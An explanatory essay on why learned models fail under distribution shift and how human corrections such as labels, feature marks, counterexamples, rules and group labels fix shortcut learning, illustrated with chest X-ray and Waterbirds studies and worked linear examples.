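# Which Forms of Human Correction Best Fix Robustness and Generalisation Failures in Learned Models

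## What counts as a generalisation failure, and what can a person correct?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following step-by-step instructions. A model for classifying X-rays contains millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them gradually until the model's answers match the answers attached to many past X-rays. These models often do well on new examples of the same sort but much worse when conditions change. Researchers call this drop in performance a generalisation failure. People can try to repair it in ways such as labelling more examples, marking the evidence that matters, stating a rule, or taking over when the machine makes a mistake. These are all forms of human correction, which is any information a person supplies, beyond the original training data, to change what a model has learned.

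Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) documented one such failure in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained a neural network, a model built from layers of simple connected units, on X-rays from the first two sources to detect pneumonia. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect network would score 1. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

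Much of the higher figure came from the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking X-rays by hospital alone scored 0.861. The network scored 0.805 when tested only on Mount Sinai X-rays and 0.733 when tested only on NIH ones. The Indiana figure is uncertain because that set had only 39 pneumonia cases, but a second experiment supports the same conclusion. Zech and colleagues drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how common pneumonia was at each. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on X-rays from the two training hospitals and 0.732 on those from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 on Indiana.

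A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. It responded strongly to a metal token that technicians place on the patient during imaging. This does not prove that the pneumonia network used the token. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) tested COVID-19 models more directly by swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of disease rose in the negative image and fell in the positive one, by more than swaps of random patches could explain. These models lost half of their predictive performance on data from other hospitals.

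### Training data, test data and distribution shift

Developers normally hold some data back from training. Zech and colleagues trained on 70% of the NIH and Mount Sinai patients, used 10% for choices such as when to stop training, and kept 20% as a test set. Such a test set shows when a model has merely memorised its training examples, but it cannot show when a model relies on the patient's hospital, because hospital and disease are correlated in the test data just as they are in the training data.

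The metal token is a spurious cue, a feature that is correlated with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. A valid cue, such as clouding in the lung, is relevant to the right answer wherever the task is posed. A shortcut is a decision strategy that relies on a spurious cue and fails when that cue changes. Such a change is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Examples from conditions that the training data did not represent are out-of-distribution, while the held-back NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays are in-distribution. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcuts as a major reason for the lack of clinically viable radiology models that a review found one year into the pandemic.

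Data from a new hospital provide a better test, but not a complete one. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patient positioning carried over from one of their datasets to the other, so a model could exploit positioning and still perform well on outside data. A good score at a new site shows only that the particular shifts at that site didn't hurt the model's performance.

Robustness is a looser term. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 380 papers and judged the concept ill-defined. It separates adversarial robustness, which concerns tiny changes that an attacker designs to change the model's answer, from robustness to natural disturbances, such as grain in a photograph taken in poor light. Testing either kind means altering an input slightly and checking whether the answer stays the same. Generalisation to new conditions concerns inputs that differ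 as a population, because they come from other patients, other machines or other working practices. The two overlap, since enough grain also shifts the distribution, but a model may tolerate grain on every Mount Sinai X-ray and still fail on X-rays from Indiana.

### Why average accuracy hides the failure

Suppose a model has learned to predict pneumonia for X-rays from hospital A and no pneumonia for X-rays from hospital B. The invented numbers here describe its results on 10,000 test X-rays with the same mix of cases as its training data.

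| Group | X-rays | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, hospital A | 4,900 | 4,802 | 98% |
| Pneumonia, hospital B | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| No pneumonia, hospital A | 100 | 42 | 42% |
| No pneumonia, hospital B | 4,900 | 4,802 | 98% |
| All X-rays | 10,000 | 9,676 | 96.8% |

A group is the set of examples that share a class and a value of the spurious cue, and a group label is an annotation that identifies an example's group. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, here 30%. Average group accuracy is the unweighted mean of the group accuracies, here 67%. It equals the overall accuracy the unchanged model would have if all four groups were equally common.

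The choice of measure can determine whether a correction looks like an improvement. Suppose a correction raises accuracy to 90% in both small groups and lowers it by two points in each large group. Overall accuracy falls from 96.8% to 95.9%, so a developer who tracks only that number will reject the correction. But average group accuracy rises from 67% to 93%, and worst-group accuracy triples.

Real models show the same gap. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water and land backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A network with standard training averaged 97.3% accuracy on in-distribution test images but 60.0% on its worst group.

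Both group measures require someone to suspect the cue already and to label the groups. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, puts detection before repair for this reason. Accuracy estimates are also unreliable for rare groups. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) built datasets with the same 49-1-1-49 split as the table, to mimic fields where data are scarce. Their validation sets, which developers use to choose between versions of a model, held 200 images with two in each rare group, so accuracy on a rare group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

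### What a person can supply, and where it enters

Training can be written as a search:

θ̂ = the θ in Θ that minimises Σ L(x, y; θ), summed over all (x, y) in D

D is the dataset of inputs x with their right answers y. Θ is the set of parameter settings θ that the developer allows. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, use this formula to identify the three places where a correction can be made: the data D, the training objective built from L, or the model itself through Θ. In one example, a public official wants a funding model to favour a project more the larger the population it serves. An engineer can add or remove examples until the data show that pattern, add a penalty to the loss whenever the model breaks it, or allow only parameter settings that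 follow it.

The main forms of correction differ in what they ask of the person and in their usual point of entry.

| Form | What the person does | Where it usually enters |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Gives the right answer for an example, or says which group it belongs to | Data; group labels can also reweight the training objective |
| Feature feedback | Marks which parts of an input should, or should not, count towards the answer | Training objective, as a penalty or reward for relying on the marked parts |
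| Counterexamples | Edits an example so that only the valid cue or only the spurious cue changes, and attaches the right label | Data |
| Rules | States a condition that the model's answers must satisfy | Training objective, as a penalty for violations; sometimes data or the model itself |
| Descriptions in ordinary language | Says in words what the model gets wrong | Any of the three, once a person or program has translated the words |
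| Takeovers | Takes control from an acting system when it errs, and shows the right action | Data for the policy, the part of the system that chooses actions |
| Comparisons | Says which of several behaviours is better | Training objective, through a reward function: a numerical score that the system learns to maximise |
| Reasons | Explains why an answer or action is right | Data, as text for the model to train on |

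Many of these corrections reach the model through fine-tuning, the further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. The same form of correction can be applied in different ways. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes a person who marks a coloured corner of an image as irrelevant. An engineer can turn that mark into a penalty on the model's use of the corner, or into new training images with the corner altered. The person's work is the same in both cases, but the results may differ.

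Chen and colleagues also sort feedback by scope. Observation-level feedback concerns particular examples, such as a radiologist's annotations on individual X-rays. Domain-level feedback concerns the task as a whole, such as a radiologist naming the region that matters in any chest X-ray. They give the example of a lawyer reviewing a model that predicts reoffending. If the lawyer says that some factor usually matters little, the engineer can generate examples in which the factor and the outcome are unrelated, or penalise the model for its sensitivity to the factor. If the lawyer has only a general sense of what the model should not do, the engineer may have to ask a series of questions about pairs of cases to get feedback specific enough to use.

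Labels, counterexamples, takeovers and comparisons mostly apply to single cases, while rules mostly apply to the whole task. Feature feedback, descriptions and reasons can apply to either. For example, a radiologist can outline the lungs on 500 X-rays, or say once that only the lungs matter. Saying it once takes far less of the radiologist's time, but somebody else then has to find the lungs in every image.

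Chen and colleagues consider only models that learn from inputs with known answers. For systems that act, *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, by Cui, Koppol and colleagues, gives the example of a warehouse robot that restocks shelves. A person can demonstrate a grasp, adjust the robot's grasp before it fails, or choose between two grasps that the robot proposes. Choosing is the easiest of these for the person but also the most limited, because they can't convey a good grasp if both options are bad.

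### What "most effective" could mean

Cui and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no single best kind of interaction for a given task. Friedrich and colleagues likewise began with the hypothesis that a method that does better on one criterion does worse on another. Four criteria matter here.

The gain under shift is how much a correction raises accuracy on data where the spurious cue no longer correlates with the answer. If people know the cue, they can measure this gain with worst-group and average group accuracy. Otherwise, they have to use data from a new site, which has the weakness that DeGrave and colleagues found.

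Human effort is hard to compare across forms of correction because a mark, a rule and a takeover take different amounts of work. Friedrich and colleagues count how many marked images each method needs, but counting pieces of feedback doesn't capture these differences. Chen and colleagues point out that feedback on the whole task may take workshops and focus groups, while labelling platforms can collect feedback on single cases quickly. Cui and colleagues found no common measure of the effort teaching takes. Studies mostly record how long the work took or ask people how taxing it felt, but time misses part of the burden and people's ratings vary widely.

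A correction method should tolerate human error because people tire, misunderstand the task or work with clumsy tools, and crowdworkers paid by volume have a reason to hurry. Friedrich and colleagues test for this tolerance by giving methods incomplete marks and arbitrary ones. Incomplete marks should still help, but arbitrary marks should leave accuracy roughly unchanged, since a method that improves accuracy no matter what the person marks cannot be learning from the marks. Many experiments don't test this tolerance because they replace the person. In one method that Delzer and Bender tested, an expert is supposed to judge edited images, but they note that an unbiased model can take the expert's place, which makes large experiments easier to run and repeat. Such an experiment can show that a correction works when the teacher is reliable, but it gives little evidence of how well the correction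 would work with a hurried radiologist.

Reach is the extent to which a correction helps beyond the cases, or the cue, that the person had in mind. The pneumonia data show why reach is separate from the size of the gain. Suppose a radiologist marks the metal token as irrelevant on every X-ray and the model stops using it. The model would still have many other ways to tell where an X-ray came from. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough for their network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Another network distinguished X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its inpatient wards without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

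## Why do models fail under new conditions, and why do more labels of the same kind often not help?

Ordinary training does not distinguish valid cues from spurious ones. Four things affect which cues a model relies on: how well a spurious cue predicts the training labels, how simple that cue is, which of several equally accurate solutions training happens to reach, and which conditions are missing from the data. Researchers study these causes under many names, including shortcut learning, simplicity bias and Clever Hans (Delzer and Bender). *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey of the field by Ye and colleagues (2024), traces the last name to a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's body language.

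### A model with two cues

Suppose a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The valid cue x₁ is the bird's shape, the spurious cue x₂ is the background, and y is the right answer. Each is +1 for water and −1 for land. A linear model multiplies each cue by a number called a weight and adds the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

A positive score means waterbird, a negative score means landbird, and training moves the score towards y. Suppose that x₁, x₂ and y are equal in every training example. Fitting the waterbirds exactly then requires w₁ + w₂ = 1, and fitting the landbirds requires −w₁ − w₂ = −1, which is the same equation. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 therefore fits the data perfectly, including (1, 0), which uses only the shape, and (0, 1), which uses only the background.

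Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. If both weights start at zero, they change identically, because the two cues always have the same value in training, and they end at (0.5, 0.5). Of all the weights that fit the training data perfectly, these have the smallest w₁² + w₂². When the background reverses, so that every waterbird stands on land and every landbird on water, the score is 0.5y − 0.5y = 0 and the model cannot classify the bird.

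A million more photographs of the same kind would only repeat the equation w₁ + w₂ = 1. Even if every label were correct, the photographs would add nothing that favours the shape over the background. As with the X-rays, testing on held-back photographs from the same source wouldn't expose the problem.

### Spurious cues that improve accuracy

Cues in real data seldom agree this perfectly, and a spurious cue can carry information that the valid cue lacks. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs did not show, in which case the most accurate model for those photographs has to use the ink. But if the model is meant to help doctors make that judgement,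 the ink won't be there yet.

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, use a small mathematical model to work out when this happens. The cues are now ordinary numbers instead of +1 or −1, and a hidden common cause z links them. With every coefficient set to 1, the model is:

z = u_z
x₁ = z + u₁
x₂ = z + u₂
y = x₁ + u_y

The four u terms are independent random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Only x₁ affects y, while x₂ is correlated with y because both depend on z. Least squares, which finds the weights with the smallest average squared error, gives:

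w₁ = [Var(x₂)Cov(x₁, y) − Cov(x₁, x₂)Cov(x₂, y)] / [Var(x₁)Var(x₂) − Cov(x₁, x₂)²]

w₂ = [Var(x₁)Cov(x₂, y) − Cov(x₁, x₂)Cov(x₁, y)] / [Var(x₁)Var(x₂) − Cov(x₁, x₂)²]

Var is variance, which measures how widely a quantity spreads, and Cov is covariance, which measures how far two quantities move together. Here both cues have variance 2, Cov(x₁, x₂) = 1, Cov(x₁, y) = 2 and Cov(x₂, y) = 1. So w₁ = (4 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 1 and w₂ = (2 − 2)/(4 − 1) = 0. The spurious cue, x₂, gets no weight even though it correlates with the answer, because it doesn't improve a prediction that already uses x₁.

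Now suppose the model sees x₁ only through a measurement with independent noise of variance v. Var(x₁) in the formulas becomes 2 + v and nothing else changes, so w₁ = 3/(3 + 2v) and w₂ = v/(3 + 2v). With v = 1 the weights are (0.6, 0.2). With v = 3 the two weights are equal, and as v grows they approach (0, 0.5). The spurious cue gains weight because it helps reconstruct the part of x₁ obscured by noise.

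Using the spurious cue also lowers error on new data like the training data. With v = 1, the model with weights (0.6, 0.2) has an average squared error of 1.60, while the best model that ignores x₂ has an error of 1.67. A developer who tests only on held-out data of this kind would therefore keep the cue. If x₂ later reverses its relation to z, the first model's error rises to 1.92, while the second's stays at 1.67. More training data of the same kind would not prevent this, because it would only bring the fitted weights closer to (0.6, 0.2).

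Kaushik and colleagues argue that deep networks have a similar problem because, with limited data, they learn an imperfect version of the valid cue, and that imperfection acts like measurement noise. In their model, if someone sets x₁ independently of z, the two cues no longer move together, and w₂ falls to zero even when the measurement is noisy. They suggest that people who edit examples do something similar ("Do edited counterexamples teach more than marks?" covers those experiments). They call the analysis speculative, and one of its results depends on the direction of causation. If the answer produces the cues, as when a reviewer's opinion shapes the wording of a review, the spurious cue generally gets some weight even without measurement noise.

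### The preference for simple features

A network may also fail to use a valid cue that it can measure. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features of differing simplicity could each predict the right answer alone. They defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight cuts needed to separate the two classes. The simplest feature needed one cut, while the others needed four because the classes alternated in five bands.

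To see which features a network used, researchers shuffled one feature's values among the test examples and measured the drop in performance. Shuffling the simple feature reduced performance to chance. Shuffling all the complex features made no difference, even when there were 249. Networks also relied on the simpler feature in images that placed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy from the digit and ignored the photograph, although one of them could reach 95.4% from the photographs alone.

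In another dataset, the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature allowed 100%. The networks still used only the simple one and stayed at about 95%. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100%, so lack of data was not the obstacle. Neither combining several networks nor training on inputs altered to fool them made the networks use the complex features. These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the preference for simple features is as strong elsewhere.

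Linear models fail under new conditions partly because their features differ in scale. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that training that favours small weights also favours features with a wide spread, because a small weight on such a feature is enough to move the score. Suppose the background in the bird example takes the values +2 and −2. A perfect fit now needs w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, and the smallest weights that achieve it are (0.2, 0.4). When the background reverses, the score is 0.2y − 0.8y = −0.6y, so the model gets every bird wrong. Holstege and colleagues reduced this preference by whitening the data, which means rescaling them so that every direction of variation has the same spread. Whitening needs no human input, but it cannot help if the cues never disagree, because the data then vary in only one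 direction.

More data can help if the shortcut makes mistakes in training. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the training answers. The total length is the number of bits needed to describe a decision strategy, plus the number of examples N times the extra bits each answer needs because the strategy is imperfect. In an invented example, a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and 0.5 extra bits per example, while a strategy based on the valid cue takes 600 bits and 0.1 per example. The valid cue then gives the shorter total description only when N exceeds 1,250.

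The same reasoning predicts that even more data can do harm. Suppose a third strategy takes 5,600 bits to describe but needs no extra bits per example, because it also identifies which hospital or camera each example came from. Beyond N = 50,000 it has the shortest description, and it may fail at a new hospital. Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks. The dataset sizes at which networks switched cues had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes, out of a maximum of 1.

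This explains why more labels of the same kind often fail to help. They help when they include enough exceptions, where the shortcut gives the wrong label, that relying on it substantially raises training error. The two-cue example has no exceptions, so the shortcut never raises training error, however many labels are added.

### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-back data but behave differently elsewhere. The two-cue model shows how a chance difference in starting weights can determine which model it returns. Gradient descent takes the weights to (0.7, 0.3) if they start at (0.4, 0) instead of zero, and to (0.3, 0.7) if they start at (0, 0.4). Both models fit the training data perfectly, but when the background reverses, the first gets every bird right and the second gets every bird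 wrong.

Real networks also start from random weights. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and changed only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on photographs held back from training, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of them, the copies averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the altered ones.

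The choice of seed also affected how much language models relied on gender stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a model to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All the versions had an accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between a version's tendency to link an occupation with women and the actual share of women in that occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

An epidemic forecast can fit early case counts and still be wrong about the peak. In a standard model, early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, not β and D separately. A transmission rate of 0.2 with 10 infectious days gives the same early growth as a rate of 0.6 with 2 infectious days, but the first epidemic peaks with about 15% of the population infected at once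 and the second with about 1.5%. Counting early cases more carefully wouldn't distinguish the two. Epidemiologists narrow the choice with outside knowledge, such as data on how long patients carry the virus.

Making a model ignore the ink lowers its accuracy on data like the training data. When the training process is underspecified, a correction need not lower that accuracy, because a model that uses the valid cue is already among the equally accurate ones and the correction only has to select it.

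### Gaps in coverage

Sometimes the training data contain nothing about a condition under which the model will be used. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting weights. The training photographs came from four types of camera. The copies' performance varied more on a fifth type than on the standard test set. Two of the copies gave probabilities that were about equally reliable on the four original types but differed markedly in reliability on the fifth.

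A third cue in the bird example shows why. Let x₃ be a tint that only a new camera produces, so that x₃ is 0 in every training photograph. Its weight has no effect on the scores of those photographs, so training leaves the weight at its random starting value. In photographs from the new camera, x₃ is 1, and that random value is added to every score. More photographs from the old cameras would not change the weight, but labelled photographs from the new camera would correct it. Ordinary labelling therefore helps here if the labels come from the missing conditions. Systems that act can create such gaps themselves, because one error can lead them into situations that nobody demonstrated ("Which corrections work for systems that act?").

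### Do larger pretrained models still have these problems?

Many current models are pretrained on a broad collection of data before they are trained for any particular task. Marty and colleagues' theory suggests this should help, because a pretrained model has already learned much of what a complex cue requires and can switch to that cue with fewer examples. D'Amour and colleagues' results partly support this. A larger image model, pretrained on a much bigger collection, averaged 55.5% on the pixelated photographs, compared with 19.7% for the smaller network. But copies of the larger model still varied far more on some altered photographs than on ordinary ones.

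Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that match images with text, without training them further. The models had 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. Larger models tended to be more accurate on ImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between size and accuracy. The correlation between size and worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on photographs of faces, where the models had to identify hair colour and gender was the spurious cue. It was 0.05 on composite images of cars, where the background and a nearby object were spurious cues. Among models that differed only in size, the larger ones averaged 2.6 points higher on ImageNet but 4.2 points lower in worst-group accuracy on the cars. The car results varied widely, and the larger model did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13.

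The training data mattered more consistently. Training set size had a correlation of 0.41 with worst-group accuracy on the cars. Models trained on one filtered collection of about two billion image-text pairs averaged 78.7% on that measure, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. The two groups of models also differed in design, so Sarridis and colleagues probably go too far in attributing the gap to filtering alone. But when they held the design fixed, filtered and larger datasets still tended to produce better results.

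Language models pick up spurious cues from the training that turns them into assistants. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that when Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the right answer. They built a program that searches for prompts that trigger such misplaced behaviour, with another language model as the judge. The search returned 75 prompts for unwarranted contradiction, of which 52% triggered it in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 9% in Claude Opus 4.5. Because the program looks for failures, these figures don't measure how often users would encounter them.

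Murray and colleagues traced many of Tülu 3's failures to patterns in its training data, which are public. They point out that the examples demonstrate a desired behaviour but rarely show when it should not occur. For instance, a model may see many corrections of users' false statements but few similar questions about true ones. More corrections of false statements would not clarify when the model shouldn't correct the user.

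Human feedback can introduce spurious cues too. Reward models learn to predict which answers people prefer, and Ye and colleagues describe some that favour longer answers regardless of accuracy. They conclude that adding parameters will not solve the problem and could make it worse.

### What a correction adds

In the two-cue example, the training data give only the equation w₁ + w₂ = 1. Each of the following corrections adds a second condition, which leaves (1, 0) as the only solution.

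| Correction | Example | Condition it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Label on a conflicting case | A person labels a photograph of a waterbird on land | w₁ − w₂ = 1 |
| Mark against the spurious cue | A person marks the background as irrelevant, and an engineer penalises w₂² | w₂ = 0 |
| Counterexample | A person replaces the water behind a waterbird with land and keeps the label | w₁ − w₂ = 1 |
| Rule | A person states that changing the background must not change the score | w₂ = 0 |

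The corrections reach the same weights but take very different amounts of work. Someone has to find a conflicting case before labelling it, and if one bird in a thousand appears on the unusual background, a person labelling photographs at random will go through about a thousand to find it. That one case also has little influence on training. With 999 ordinary photographs and one conflicting one, gradient descent approaches w₁ + w₂ = 1 at 999 times the rate at which it approaches w₁ − w₂ = 1, so a developer who stops training early may get a model that is still close to (0.5, 0.5). A counterexample requires no search, but someone has to make it by editing a photograph. Marking the background as irrelevant or writing a rule about it takes moments in this example, but only if the person already knows that the background is the problem.

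These corrections also differ in how many spurious cues they address. Suppose the lighting, x₃, also matches the answer in every training photograph. A mark against the background removes w₂, but the smallest-weight solution is then (0.5, 0, 0.5), so the model relies on the lighting instead. A counterexample that changes only the background also leaves the model relying on the lighting. If the person instead changes the bird's shape, keeps the background and lighting the same, and reverses the label, the smallest-weight solution is (1, 0, 0). This edit stops the model from relying on either spurious cue, even if the person never noticed the lighting.

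Human error also affects the two kinds of correction differently. If a person labels many conflicting cases and gets 10% of them wrong, least squares gives (0.9, 0.1), which still classifies every bird correctly. If the person makes a single mark for the whole task and puts it on the bird instead of the background, the result is (0, 1), because there are no other marks to offset the mistake.

Which correction is worth its cost depends partly on what information the training data lack.

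| Cause | Why more labels of the same kind may not help | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| A spurious cue improves accuracy | They confirm that the cue is useful | That the cue will stop being useful, or examples where the valid cue varies independently of it |
| Training prefers simple features | They contain too few exceptions to make the shortcut costly | More cases where the simple cue gives the wrong answer, or an instruction not to use it |
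| Underspecification | Every competing solution already fits them | Any fact on which the equally accurate models disagree |
| A gap in coverage | They come from conditions the data already represent | Right answers from the missing conditions, or knowledge that applies there |

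## How far do labels go?

Ordinary labelling often turns up few cases where the valid cue and the spurious cue disagree. In Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues' dataset of bird composites, 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird on the unusual background. Labelling another 500 images from the same source would therefore add only about 25 such cases. People can do better by choosing which examples to label, or by recording information other than the correct label.

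### Labels on cases the model is unsure of

In active learning, the model's output determines which examples people label. An engineer trains the model on a small labelled set, runs it on a large unlabelled pool, and sends people the examples with the least certain predictions. The engineer then adds the new labels, retrains the model and repeats the process. The usual measure of certainty is the probability the model assigns to its most probable answer, so a photograph with a 55% probability of showing a waterbird comes before one with 95%.

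The two-cue bird model shows when uncertainty sampling works. With weights (0.5, 0.5), a waterbird on land scores 0, while a bird on its usual background scores +1 or −1. This makes the waterbird on land the most uncertain case in the pool, so a person labels it first. If the weights are (0, 1) instead, the same bird scores −1, exactly like a landbird on land. The model is then wrong about the bird but as confident as usual, so uncertainty sampling gives it no priority.

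*Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) compared uncertainty sampling with random labelling, using the datasets' existing labels in place of a person's answers. On Waterbirds, a pretrained image model using uncertainty sampling selected birds on backgrounds that didn't match their habitat far more often than chance would. Its accuracy on images where the background no longer predicted the bird was 11 points higher than with the same number of random labels. It also matched the final accuracy of random labelling with a fifth as many labels. The reduction was smaller for photographs from wildlife cameras, where random labelling needed 1.8 times as many labels, and for product reviews, where it needed 1.3 times as many.

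Uncertainty sampling either did not help models without pretraining or made them worse. Tamkin and colleagues found that bird and background were much easier to separate in the internal features of pretrained models than in those of models without pretraining. This may be why the pretrained models were less confident when bird and background did not match.

Finding the right cases is not enough if they have little influence on training. *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Chew and Wang, 2026) started with 4,500 labelled examples and added 500 more in batches of 100, again taking the labels from existing datasets. On average, 3.6% of randomly chosen examples broke the spurious correlation, compared with 35.8% of those chosen because the model had low confidence in its predictions. On images with a digit above a photograph, like those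 of Shah and colleagues, choosing by low confidence raised accuracy on such examples from 25.4% to 40.6%. But on Waterbirds, BADGE, a more elaborate selection method, reached 39.1%, below the 43.8% from random choice.

Chew and Wang give two reasons why new labels can have so little effect. A batch of 100 makes up only about 2% of the training loss when an engineer adds it to 4,500 old examples. A large network can also memorise the new cases and otherwise keep its shortcut. Their method therefore keeps the new labels apart. In its simplest form, it minimises:

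L_old(θ) + L_new(θ − η∇L_old(θ))

The second pair of brackets contains the parameters after a trial gradient descent step of size η on the old labels. L_new measures the loss on the new labels after that step. Training therefore favours parameters from which learning the old examples also helps with the new ones. The full method also accounts for earlier batches, and it raised the BADGE result on Waterbirds from 39.1% to 69.0% with the same number of labels.

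None of this helps if the model is confidently wrong and the informative cases never reach a person. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, describe a model trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats. It learns to classify by colour, so it confidently labels a white dog as a cat. To find such errors, they consider only examples that the model has confidently put in a class where mistakes are serious. A program sorts these into clusters with similar features and confidence, and a labeller checks one example from each. The labeller then concentrates on clusters where errors have turned up, but still samples those that have had few checks. The search does no better than chance unless the errors cluster and the recorded features distinguish them.

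Uncertainty sampling can miss confident errors, even in pretrained models. In *ALVIN*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2024) give an example from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually go with contradiction in the training data, so a model may confidently label a sentence as a contradiction when it follows. They tested BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, on six text datasets. When they labelled 10% of the pool, uncertainty sampling gave an average in-distribution accuracy of 78.2%, compared with 76.5% for random labelling, but average out-of-distribution accuracy was almost the same, at 64.9% compared with 64.7%.

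Korakakis and colleagues' own method reached 69.4% on out-of-distribution data. It identifies labelled examples that the model never gets right during training, or gets right and later gets wrong. It then finds unlabelled examples whose internal representations lie between these and typical examples of the same class, and sends the most uncertain ones to people to label.

### Labels that say which group an example belongs to

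If people know the spurious cue, they can record its value for every training example, and an engineer can train the model to do well in every group. Sagawa and colleagues did this with group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO). Ordinary training minimises the total loss, while Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group:

θ̂ = the θ in Θ that minimises the largest of L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, L_m(θ)

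L_g is the average loss on group g, and m is the number of groups. The algorithm gives each group a weight q_g, and the weights add up to 1. It repeatedly increases the weights of groups with high losses:

new q_g = q_g exp(ηL_g) / Σ_h q_h exp(ηL_h)

It then changes the model's parameters to reduce the weighted loss. The table shows one weight update with invented losses and a step size η of 1. For simplicity, this update covers all four groups at once, whereas the real algorithm works through small batches of examples.

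| Group | Loss | Old weight | Old weight × exp(loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.276 | 0.13 |
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.276 | 0.13 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.503 | 0.23 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.120 | 0.51 |

Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images but now carry 51% of the weight. Once another group's loss exceeds theirs, that group starts to gain weight instead.

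Group DRO did not work reliably when Sagawa and colleagues trained a network until it fitted every training image. By then the loss was close to zero in every group, so Group DRO had little left to reduce. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the task is to identify hair colour and gender is the spurious cue, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% both with and without Group DRO. To prevent the perfect fit, they had to stop training early or penalise large parameters much more heavily than usual.

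With these settings tuned, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% for standard training tuned in the same way. On CelebA it reached 88.9%, compared with 47.8%. Average accuracy on in-distribution test data fell by 3.5 points on Waterbirds and 2.0 on CelebA. A simpler method, which samples all groups equally often, came close on both image datasets. But on a dataset of sentence pairs, its worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for standard training and 77.7% for Group DRO.

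These experiments needed no extra group labelling because Sagawa and colleagues chose the Waterbirds backgrounds themselves and CelebA already records gender. In a new application, people would have to label the cue in every training image, which would mean 162,770 labels for a training set the size of CelebA's.

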